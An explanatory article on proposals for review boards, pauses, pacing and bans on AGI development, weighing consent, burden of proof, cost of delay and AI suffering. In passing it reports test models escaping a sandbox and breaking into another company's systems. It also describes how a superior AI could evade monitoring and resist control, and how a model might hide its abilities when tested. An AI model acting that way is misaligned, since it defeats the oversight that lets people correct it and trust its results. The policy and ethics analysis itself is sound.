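# Ethics review and a pause before building artificial general intelligence: the proposals and the arguments

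## Review, pause and ban: what the proposals ask for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. People disagree about whether such a system exists yet. By 2023, several companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had the stated goal of building one, according to the expert survey *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). Since at least 2012, people inside and outside the field have proposed that someone other than the builders should examine this work before it goes ahead. Some have asked for the work to stop until that happens, and a few want it to stop permanently.

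The same debates also refer to superintelligence and frontier models. A superintelligence would far exceed people across most cognitive tasks. Everyday usage is looser. In *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*, Das (2025) says the term usually means a machine more intelligent than the smartest humans. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a rule for frontier models covers different models each year.

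### What counts as AGI

No definition of AGI is generally accepted, as Schuett and colleagues concede about their own. Two of the better-known ones use different standards. OpenAI's Charter, the company's statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, instead require an AI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", which they check with the kinds of test psychologists use on people.

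A system that did the work of most accountants, programmers and paralegals unaided might well satisfy the Charter even if it could not retain what it had learned the week before. But it would fail the psychological tests, which require parity across the whole profile of abilities, including memory. A system that could answer every test item when prompted by a person, but could not carry a job through alone, could pass the tests and fail the Charter. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades rival definitions against set criteria, reports the first kind of gap in real systems from the 2025 literature. These systems had strong knowledge but weak long-term memory, so they did not qualify. The paper also criticizes the psychological definition for leaving open whether prompted performance is enough.

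Differences between definitions of AGI would matter more in a statute than in conversation, because a developer accused of building AGI without permission could point to whichever definition its system does not meet. Small changes in wording can also greatly change which systems a law covers. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, the sponsors of a 2026 bill in the US Congress, first summarised it in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* as covering AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That description fits the definition of AGI at the head of this section, even though the bill's title refers to superintelligence. Their statement on introducing the bill, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead described AI that "exceeds" people across most domains.

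Another difficulty is that all these definitions describe a finished system, while a rule that applies before training needs something an official can measure in advance. Drafters therefore use proxies. A framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 would place duties on developers that train models with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (the elementary arithmetic steps of a computation) and that also either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A compute threshold does not measure intelligence, but a company can work out before training whether it will cross it. Anthropic wants to move to thresholds based on capability later because it expects dangerous models to need less computation over time.

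The dispute over how to define AGI gained a concrete example on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believes the company has reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). OpenAI has not officially claimed this, and days earlier its chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*). The model can operate a computer, write and test software, and carry out long office tasks with little supervision. OpenAI says the model also found and exploited two unknown flaws in Google's V8 browser engine during testing. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, in Business Standard, gives its scores as 72.6 per cent on a test of computer use and 41.4 per cent on a test of automating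 multi-step workflows, which is hard to reconcile with outperforming people at most valuable work. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with software that let it keep its reasoning between moves and 62.7 per cent on the standard set-up. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, called Astra the best model it had ever tested but declined to treat the result as proof of AGI, because closed puzzles do not resemble the open world (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*).

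### Where a rule can apply

A frontier model passes through roughly four stages. The first is the research proposal, when staff have a plan and a budget but no model. The second is the training run, which starts with pretraining. This is the longest and most expensive part of the run, when the model learns its basic abilities from a large body of data. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that Astra's training probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. In the third stage, the company's own staff use the model for testing, programming and further research. The fourth is public release, when customers get access.

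Drafters of a law can easily overlook internal use. A 2025 Senate bill, in the copy on Congress.wiki, defines "deploy" as giving access to a system outside the custody of its developer, so a company could run a powerful model on its own servers for a year without deploying it. A rule that applies only at release would come too late to prevent harm during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

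Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, has done most to turn attention to the earlier stages. In its full form, it requires little or no human work. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet reached that point but that it "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for", as Fortune (2026) reported. The company also said its engineers were producing eight times as much code as the 2021–2025 average, though lines of code are a poor measure of progress. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, provided a better measure in November, after Anthropic let it examine internal data. Its researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and they believed that help from AI explained much of the difference, according to WPXI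 in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

A company can use a model to help build its successor before releasing either one. An inspection at release would then cover only the last model in the chain, and the company's own researchers may be unable to explain the earlier work, because they may understand it less well than when they wrote the code themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has accordingly moved his proposed checks earlier. In June he proposed that models pass an inspection before release, modelled on aircraft certification. By 30 November he wanted companies to assess risks when they start training a frontier model and again when they start using it internally, as the Japanese outlet Mynavi News reported in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). He also wanted a legal waiting period of about 60 to 90 days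 before companies may use a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself. During the wait, a model that the company has cleared for internal use may still do security and safety research, and human researchers get time to study it.

### Four demands

Prior review requires a developer to submit its plans or model to an examiner (a board, a licensed firm or a public agency) and wait for the examination to finish before taking a stated step. Only that step stops, and only for that developer. Completing the examination satisfies the demand, and a bad result blocks the step only if the examiner has the power to block it. Amodei's November principles would let the authorities stop a model's release, training or internal use if it poses an unacceptable risk. If the law forbids a step until a public authority permits it, lawyers would call this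 an approval regime. The executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 falls well short of this. It set up a voluntary process for sharing models with the government before release, as ExecutiveGov noted in *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, so a developer that declines to take part does not have to wait.

A pause is a temporary stop to a defined activity. Everyone who carries on that activity must stop, including those with good safety records. It ends on a set date or when an exit condition is met. The signatories of the 2023 open letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Anthropic would join a pause only if several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in several countries, stopped under the same conditions. A company can also pause alone. According to NDTV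 Profit in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI did so in September 2026, when it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety work, at what it called a "real competitive cost".

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping development. Amodei popularized the term in an essay published on 12 September 2026, where he wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", as The Indian Express reported. In his scheme, developers would act first by agreement among themselves and then under law. They would delay a step only until safeguards had caught up with the model's abilities and outside evaluators had confirmed it. OpenAI's proposal of 30 November is roughly a form of pacing too. Altman and Brockman want a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed people, which would rise as confidence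 in safety measures grows, and they want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

In practice, pacing can be hard to distinguish from pausing. Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In the same essay he announced that Anthropic had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, and would postpone it again if safety work was not far enough along. Smaller-scale research continues. Taken alone, the delay is a pause of one activity at one company, with a minimum length and a condition for ending it. The policy as a whole is pacing only if the run eventually goes ahead; if the safety work never caught up, the company would have stopped.

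A ban stops the building of a whole class of system. It has no end date, and evidence of safety does not lift it. A legislature must enact it, or several governments must agree to it by treaty. The Sanders–Casar bill combines a ban with a pause and a review. It would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules, and then require federal approval before deployment, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Signatories of a 2025 statement, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes in a separate draft bill, called for a "prohibition" on developing superintelligence, but they would lift it given broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Because it has conditions for ending, this prohibition is actually a pause, though possibly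 a very long one.

A hypothetical case shows how much the four proposals differ. A company plans to start its largest training run on 1 March and finish it five months later. From 1 August, its engineers want to use the new model to help build the next one, and the company plans to release the new model to customers in November.

If the law requires review before training, the company files its plan in the winter. If the examiner approves it by the end of February, the run starts on time and the company's only extra burden is the paperwork. A rival with a worse plan has to wait for approval. If the law requires review only before release, the run starts on 1 March without review, and the examiner may first see the model in the autumn, after the model has spent weeks working on its successor.

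Now suppose a six-month pause on runs of this size begins on 1 February. The company cannot start, however good its plan, and neither can the rival. Both keep selling their existing models and running smaller experiments. Unless the pause also has an exit condition, both may begin on 1 August even if nobody has learned anything.

With pacing, the March date holds only if security and alignment (work to make a model behave as people intend) are good enough for a model of that strength. Otherwise, it is delayed. The waiting period begins once the model is finished, so the model cannot be used to help build its successor before the end of September.

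A ban on superintelligence would prohibit the training run only if the new model will meet the legal definition, and in that case no plan or delay could make the run lawful. On 1 March nobody knows whether the model will meet it, so the company and the regulator would have to rely on a forecast or on a proxy such as a compute threshold. If they wrongly conclude that the model will fall below the definition, the banned system will already exist when they discover the mistake.

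### Timeline

- **2012:** A proposal for review boards that would examine AGI research.
- **March 2023:** An open letter asks for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.
- **2025:** AI scientists and others call for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and public support.
- **June 2026:** Amodei calls for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block models; Anthropic states its terms for a joint pause.
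- **12 September 2026:** Amodei proposes pacing, through embedded evaluators (outside examiners with continuing, employee-like access) and coordination between companies and then countries.
- **23 September 2026:** Sanders and Casar unveil their bill.
- **October 2026:** More than two dozen researchers propose a ten-year pause in training, enforced through chips that can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones.
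- **30 November 2026:** Amodei sets out five principles for legislation; OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence relative to people.

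## The argument for deciding before building, and the cost of delay

People who want prior review, a pause or a ban disagree about what should stop, but they mostly share one argument for stopping it:

1. AGI could do harm that nobody can reverse, so it may be impossible to correct the mistake afterwards.
2. The risk falls on people who have not agreed to it.
3. The builders have an interest in going ahead.
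4. An outside examination would improve the decision.
5. The delay costs less than it saves.

If all five claims hold, developers should wait for the examination. But a person can take the danger seriously and still think that waiting would do too much harm. Nick Bostrom comes close to that position in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which surprised many readers because he had spent years warning about extinction.

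### Harm that nobody can reverse

Engineers usually make a technology safer by learning from its failures. After an air crash, investigators study the wreckage and manufacturers change the design. This works only if people survive the failure and still control the technology. *Managing AI Risks* (2023), a consensus paper by Stuart Russell, Daniel Kahneman and others, lists an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI as one of the dangers of advanced systems.

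In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, the 2012 paper that proposed review boards, Yampolskiy and Fox explain how people might permanently lose control. Humans obey the law partly because they fear punishment and partly because they gain from cooperating. An AI far more capable than humanity could evade monitoring, resist punishment and do without human help. Unless its goals included human welfare, it would outcompete people for the matter and energy they need to live. Yampolskiy and Fox advise against handing the future to machines that do not do exactly what people want, because "we will not be able to take power back".

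Dario Amodei finds this kind of reasoning too theoretical. *Full speed ahead!*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström, quotes him as writing that people who do not build AI systems every day misjudge how easily "clean-sounding stories" turn out to be wrong. Experience gives Amodei some support, because AI systems have misbehaved often, sometimes badly, and people have so far kept control of them.

Häggström replies that if laboratory work has given Amodei reason to expect the failures to turn out well, he should explain that reason. The premise also requires much less than Yampolskiy and Fox claim. They think extinction is the likely result of badly chosen goals, while the case for review requires only a real possibility of irreparable harm. Past repairs don't settle much either, because people made them while they were still more capable than the systems they were repairing. But the premise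 gives no way to tell which system would be the first that people could not correct, so a regulator could not use it alone to decide when to start.

### Agreement from the people at risk

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi approaching a canal bridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks his passengers whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers refuse. Häggström points out that the driver at least asked, whereas the head of an AI company who releases a possibly catastrophic model has asked almost none of the people whose lives are at stake.

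In medicine, informed consent means that each patient may refuse. If each of 8.2 billion people could veto AGI, somebody would, and the same rule would have stopped most large engineering projects in history. Häggström accepts this objection. He also cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's view that anything less than a right to opt out should not be called informed consent. He therefore asks for a collective, democratic decision instead. In 2025 he described elections in which AI risk was central to the campaign and voters understood it. By 2026 he was asking for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

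No institution exists that could hold such a vote. An American election would include about 4 per cent of the people at risk. A treaty would cover more of them, but many of the governments signing it would represent people who never elected them. A citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen members of the public hear evidence and deliberate before making recommendations, could provide the understanding Häggström wants but not the authority to decide. In 2017 an Irish assembly recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, but the change required a referendum, which was held the following year.

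Waiting also imposes a risk on people who have not agreed to it. Suppose an 80-year-old with heart failure would gladly accept a one-in-ten chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for a good chance of a cure. If the majority votes to wait, she will probably die before a cure arrives. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable generally have reason to want AGI sooner than those who are young and comfortable. A vote would not remove this conflict, but it would give her a say, which a decision by a company's board does not.

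Recent polls give some idea of how Americans might answer. In an Associated Press-NORC survey, 64 per cent of US adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 8 October 2026). YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS on 16–18 September. They too wanted development to slow down, but very few wanted to stop it completely, and most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

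That same month, Data for Progress, a left-leaning polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar plan. According to Common Dreams in *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68 per cent supported it and 25 per cent opposed it. The wording of the questions explains much of the apparent conflict with the CBS result. CBS asked about AI in general, including the tools people use at work. Data for Progress described a package that combined a temporary pause with a permanent prohibition on superintelligence, so voters who wanted only the pause had to accept or reject both. Respondents were also judging a description of the bill, which its sponsors had not yet introduced.

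Opposition to superintelligence predates this year's incidents. In September 2023 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,118 Americans. In it, 63 per cent of voters said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence (Vox, *AI that's smarter than humans?*). In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 57 per cent called AI bad for society and 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction, yet half said AI was good for them personally (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, October 2026).

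These polls amount to neither consent nor a refusal of it. The respondents were all American. They gave quick answers about a pace or a policy, without being told the risks of any particular system, and nobody had promised to act on what they said. If the result had been reversed, with 68 per cent in favour of building superintelligence, campaigners for a pause would rightly have refused to treat it as humanity's permission. But the polls make it hard for a company to claim that the public has tacitly agreed.

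### What the builders stand to gain

Self-interest could make developers reckless even though a catastrophe that killed everyone would also kill them and their children. That shared danger is the best reason to doubt this, but a simple calculation that Bostrom uses for other purposes shows why it is not enough. Suppose a person expects to live another 40 years, and a successful AGI would raise this to 60. If she cares only about her own lifespan, she should accept any risk of death below one in three, because a two-thirds chance of 60 years is worth 40. Now suppose that success would also make her life twice as good, because she founded the company. She should then accept a risk of up to two in three, more than other people should, because she gains much more from success and loses no more from failure.

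Binder (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that it would be rational for selfish actors who value their own survival to accept still more. Selfish motives can include glory and ambition, which Häggström suspects drive Amodei more than profit does. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said that it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives", as Common Dreams reported.

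However, a decision can still be right when the people making it have an interest in the outcome, and both companies have halted or postponed training to their own disadvantage. Examiners have interests too, since an official who approves a disaster loses her career, while few people will blame her for a cure that arrived ten years late. Bostrom describes how the delay could continue indefinitely. If the people in charge are never very old or very sick, waiting will always suit them, and by the time they are old, younger people with the same preference will have replaced them.

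So the premise supports having a second decision-maker whose incentives differ from the builders', but not handing the whole decision to people who lose nothing from delay.

### Whether an examination would help

Yampolskiy and Fox point to precedents in medicine and genetics, where they think outside review and agreed restrictions have worked tolerably well despite weak formal enforcement. Bostrom's defence is more abstract. In one of his models, a developer has an AGI-capable system but does not know how dangerous it is. The probability of catastrophe could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent, all equally likely at the start. The developer tests the system each time safety work cuts the danger by another fifth, and the system's chance of failing a test equals its probability of causing a catastrophe. Under the best policy Bostrom computes, the developer launches early after repeated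 passes and waits after failures, and does better than one who cannot learn from tests.

The improvement is small, partly because Bostrom assumes weak tests. A system with a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe passes nine times in ten, and one with a 20 per cent chance passes eight times in ten, so a single pass barely distinguishes them. The tests are much better at catching a system that is nearly certain to cause disaster. The benefit disappears if the people in charge would launch regardless of the result.

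Häggström doubts that the tests would work even this well. No finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will encounter in use, and users kept finding new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested and hide what it can do, so the most dangerous systems could have the best pass rates. Bostrom adds that a badly designed rule might produce "safety theater", with staff filling in forms while the real risks remain.

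An examiner who doesn't trust a model's answers can still check, for instance, whether the company could stop a model that tried to copy itself. She can also refuse permission because the tests are unreliable. But unreliable tests can't establish that the system is dangerous either, so the decision then depends on what the developer is required to show.

The timing of safety research is a more awkward problem for anyone who wants to decide before building. Bostrom expects this research to go fastest just after an AGI-capable system exists, when researchers can study the system and use it to help them. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best policy, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is therefore to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before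 full deployment.

If he is right, a long review before training would use up time when delay improves safety least. But his plan requires the developer to keep a finished AGI safely in its own data centres during the pause. That is a large assumption, because the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began with models that OpenAI was still testing. The plan also requires the developer to stop at that point, possibly with a rival a few months behind. An early review can at least check whether the developer is ready to do both.

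People also disagree about whether the review should examine anything beyond whether the system will do what people intend. Some think that question is enough, because a system that does what people intend could help solve the other problems, and those problems would hardly matter if the system did not. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) rejects this as a general rule and argues that many of the challenges need preparation now. For example, an obedient superintelligence would take instructions from its owner, so people who wanted someone else to hold that power would need to settle the matter before it was switched on.

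### Who has to prove what

Häggström puts the burden of proof on developers, who should show convincingly before deployment that the risk is small. This is reasonable because developers have the model and the data, choose to create the risk, and profit from it. An outsider who had to prove danger would need access that only the developer can give.

However, neither side can meet the burden of proof if it is taken literally. Yampolskiy and Fox would like mathematical proof that an AI will keep its goals as it improves itself, but they explain why this may be impossible. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that its own reasoning is sound, and this may stop an AI from proving that its successors are safe. A rule that required such proof could amount to a permanent ban. If critics instead had to prove that an unbuilt system would be catastrophic, they would fail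 every time, and developers could always proceed.

The rule therefore needs a standard short of proof, and for extinction that means deciding what probability is tolerable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction a person would accept in exchange for the benefits of AI, and puts his own at 2 per cent. Häggström declines to name a figure, but his is well below the double-digit risk he thinks the world already faces. He notes that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people works out to an average of 8,000 deaths. But he is wary of relying on this calculation alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can justify almost anything.

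Häggström also warns against applying the limit separately to each new model. If every release carried an independent 2 per cent risk of extinction, humanity's chance of survival would fall below one half after 35 releases. A usable standard has to limit the total risk from all developers, but each developer will want to measure only the risk from its own latest model.

Two cases show how people have handled this burden. During the Manhattan Project, physicists considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and thought it very unlikely, but they still called further work "highly desirable" in a report dated 1946, after the project had tested the bomb in July 1945. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 was "probably" not yet able to replicate itself and gather resources, said that the risks needed more research, and released it. Nothing catastrophic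 followed either decision, but that does not show that the evidence was sufficient at the time, and a reviewer who demanded more would have had a fair case both times.

Advocates of waiting sometimes rely on the precautionary principle. In its strong form, the principle forbids any action that might do grave harm until someone shows that it is safe, so it forbids building AGI. But waiting might also do grave harm. People will die of diseases that AGI could have cured, and nobody has shown that a world without AGI will survive the century. Bostrom reverses a slogan to make this point, writing that one could say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. The strong principle therefore forbids both building and waiting, and cannot help anyone choose between them.

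A narrower version gives priority to avoiding harm from which humanity could never recover. People who die during a delay are lost permanently, but the survivors can still build AGI later, whereas extinction leaves no survivors. This distinction is weaker if delay could itself lead to extinction. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, notes that superintelligence might reduce other threats to humanity, such as those from synthetic biology, so postponing it prolongs exposure to them. Bostrom fears that a temporary moratorium could become permanent. Precaution therefore supports a delay with a definite end better than an open-ended one, though even a limited delay requires comparing the risks.

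### What a year of delay costs

As a simplified example, suppose that AGI would prevent half of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur worldwide each year. Delaying it by a year would then result in 30 million more deaths, while a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill 8.2 billion people. Counting only people now alive, the delay would save lives in expectation only if it lowered the probability of that catastrophe by more than 30 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.37 percentage points.

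Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, according to Common Dreams. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and a year of safety work would cut it to 9.5 per cent, the delay saves 41 million lives on average and loses 30 million, so waiting is better. If the year would cut the risk only to 9.8 per cent, it saves about 16 million lives and waiting is worse. If the risk is only 1 per cent, the year would have to remove more than a third of it for waiting to be better. A ten-year pause would have to lower the risk by roughly 3.7 percentage points to save as many lives as it loses, which is impossible if the risk starts below that.

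Bostrom does the same kind of calculation with years of life. He compares AGI to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that medicine after AGI would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching gives a longer expected life unless the risk of killing everyone exceeds 97 per cent. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years, and it falls to 33 per cent if the gain is only 20 years, as in the founder's gamble above.

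Few people face a choice between now and never, so Bostrom also calculates the best time to launch. In his basic model the ideal delay in years is

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

where p₀ is the risk of catastrophe today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ before AGI (1 in 40) and m₁ afterwards (1 in 1,400). If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the model recommends launching at once.

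Suppose safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Under the formula, it is best not to wait if the starting risk is 5 per cent, to wait about eight months if it is 20 per cent, and to wait a little over nine years if it is 50 per cent. Very slow safety progress can favour launching sooner, because waiting then reduces the risk only slightly.

For the same 20 per cent risk, the toy calculation gives a much longer wait of about 17 years, until another year of work would reduce the risk by less than 0.37 points. Part of the gap arises because Bostrom's AGI prevents nearly all deaths and the toy's prevents only half. The rest comes from the death rate. Bostrom's model assumes one death a year for every 40 people, or 2.5 per cent, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.76 per cent of the population a year. Because most people die old, a constant rate places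 many deaths too early, so his model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. The toy calculation understates deaths over long delays, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. A reasonable answer probably lies between eight months and 17 years, which is too wide a range to guide a legislator.

Counting future generations changes the result far more than any of these adjustments. Häggström cites an estimate by Bostrom, based on conservative assumptions, that 10^16 people could still live on Earth. If their lives count equally, extinction would mean the loss of 10^16 lives instead of 8.2 billion, while a year's delay would still mean the loss of about 30 million. The break-even reduction in extinction risk then falls from 0.37 percentage points to three chances in a billion, so almost any useful safety work would justify a year's delay.

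On this view, though, the main drawback of delay is the chance that something else destroys humanity first, not the 30 million deaths. If other threats carry a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year and AGI would remove them, a year's delay lowers the total risk only if it cuts the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. McAleese concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk when the danger from AI is high relative to other threats, and to increase it when that danger is relatively low.

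Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes a person-affecting view, counting only people who already exist. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* had already suggested that this view favours speed, according to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 27*. He had planned a companion analysis that counted future people, but he says in the preface to the paper's online version that it "might never get done". Häggström finds the omission infuriating, because policymakers may take the paper's conclusion as a recommendation. He adds that most people, if asked, would not accept a large risk of dying by 2030 for a chance of living to 1,000, and that Bostrom says nothing about asking them. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter who is evidently Bostrom concedes that the person-affecting view is not the one he would endorse all things considered, but thinks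 it worth studying as one part of a more complicated ethics.

The toy calculation also leaves out the fact that AGI saves the 30 million only if it works. With a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, the break-even point falls slightly, to 0.33 points. AGI would also take time to lower death rates, since new treatments need trials and factories. The calculation counts the deaths of a child and a 95-year-old as equal losses and leaves out quality of life. It also excludes disasters that kill only some people or leave everyone alive under a system they cannot control. Finally, it assumes that people are indifferent to risk, though few would flip a coin to either double their remaining life or die at once.

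The most serious problem with the toy calculation is its assumption that a year's delay simply moves everything back by a year. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, so that developers would advance more suddenly when it ended. Development could also move to military programmes or to countries that take less care. In either case the delay would increase the risk, and no value placed on future generations would justify it. The whole calculation depends on how much risk a particular year of delay would remove, and nobody has a reliable way to measure that.

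### Systems that might suffer

Another argument for restraint concerns harm to the AI itself, so it would hold even if AGI never harmed a human. Yampolskiy and Fox note that a general AI, especially one modelled on the human mind, might be able to feel physical or mental pain. Various experiments on it would then be unethical, for much the same reason that researchers may not experiment freely on people or animals. Yampolskiy and Fox would prefer to design machines that cannot suffer and to treat them as tools.

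In *Artificial Suffering*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021) proposes a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He argues from the principle that nobody should risk increasing the total amount of suffering in the universe without very good reasons. Conscious machines might one day greatly outnumber people, and many of them might suffer in ways their makers could not detect, so the increase could be enormous and irreversible. Scientists have no good theory of consciousness and no account of suffering that applies to hardware as well as brains, so they cannot calculate the risk. Metzinger thinks it is wrong to go ahead without that calculation when the potential harm is so large.

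Metzinger would also require researchers to reduce that ignorance. Depending on what they learned, governments could lift the ban before 2050, extend it or replace it with narrower rules. As a start, he lists four conditions he thinks are necessary for suffering, including conscious experience and a conscious model of oneself. If he is right, an engineer who could reliably prevent any one of them would prevent suffering, which is roughly what Yampolskiy and Fox want. However, Metzinger admits that the research needed to understand artificial suffering might be what first produces it.

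*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) says that Metzinger's argument is unsound as it stands because it rests on a category error. One could support such a charge by holding that words like "suffering" apply only to living creatures, so a suffering computer makes no more sense than a thirsty one. If that is true, the ban would protect nobody. But Metzinger's argument requires only that nobody yet knows whether machines can suffer. His critics would need to be confident enough in their own view to risk a very large number of possible victims if they are wrong. Another objection is that conscious machines might also be happy, and a ban would prevent that too. Metzinger answers that reducing suffering takes priority over increasing happiness, which many people would dispute.

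In *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, Butlin and Lappas (2025) ask for much less and would let work continue. They offer five principles, covering the aims and methods of research, the sharing of knowledge and what organisations tell the public, and want research organisations to adopt commitments like these publicly and voluntarily. They include companies with no interest in consciousness, since anyone developing advanced AI might create a conscious system by accident. A company that accepts this warning knowingly runs that risk, so its ordinary training runs might fall under Metzinger's stricter ban.

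## Review boards for AGI research

University scientists who want to experiment on people must first submit their plans to a review board, a standing committee that can approve, restrict or refuse them. In 2012, Yampolskiy and Fox proposed similar boards for AI research, expanding on a conference paper Yampolskiy had given the year before. Their proposal appears under the heading "Unconstrained AI Research is Unethical".

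The board would consist of AI experts trained in the ethics of advanced AI. They would review each proposal and decide whether it concerned narrow AI or might lead to AGI. Narrow AI does one kind of job, such as sorting mail or checking spelling, and Yampolskiy and Fox consider research on it "certainly ethical". If a project might lead to AGI, the board would supervise it, limit its funding, or ban it partly or completely. Research on safety measures for AGI would be encouraged, as long as its risks were not out of proportion to its benefits.

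Yampolskiy and Fox give no rule for choosing between supervision and a ban. They call AGI research unethical "without careful safety design in advance", which suggests that a project with a good safety design would be supervised rather than banned. But a board that required the mathematical proof they ideally want would have banned almost everything in 2012 except safety research. They don't say who would appoint the board, what law would support it or how a researcher could appeal.

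Their paper outlines a possible form of supervision, in which the developer would keep the AI in a sealed environment and experts would screen the questions people ask it. For example, a scientist with two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to develop, might ask the AI which to try first. A bad answer would delay the cure by three years but do no other harm, because people designed both cures and would test them anyway. Yampolskiy and Fox expect such screening to help mainly while the AI is less capable than the people reviewing it.

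### Boards with legal force

Richard Posner, then a US federal judge, had already considered a board with the force of law in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). Researchers in certain dangerous fields would have to submit their projects to a federal catastrophic-risk assessment board, which would forbid any that created an undue risk to human survival. The board could apply the same test to a particle accelerator, an engineered virus or an AI, so it would not need to decide whether a project was aimed at AGI.

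A review board would, however, need to estimate the probability of extinction. Posner favours weighing costs against benefits, and he put a deliberately low value of $600 trillion on the survival of humanity. At that value, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected cost of $600 million, and a 1 per cent chance, $6 trillion. Informed people's estimates of the risk from AGI differ by at least that much, so the board's decision would depend largely on who sat on it. Physicists assessing an accelerator can at least point to cosmic rays, which have produced similar collisions in nature for billions of years.

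Grant Wilson, a lawyer, proposed an international version of the review board in *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* (2013). Under his treaty, a body of experts would assess whole fields of research, rather than individual proposals, and decide whether there was a reasonable level of concern. If so, member states would have to regulate the research or even prohibit it temporarily. Wilson also wanted organisations to oversee researchers' ethics, and he wanted scientific publications to be checked for dangerous material.

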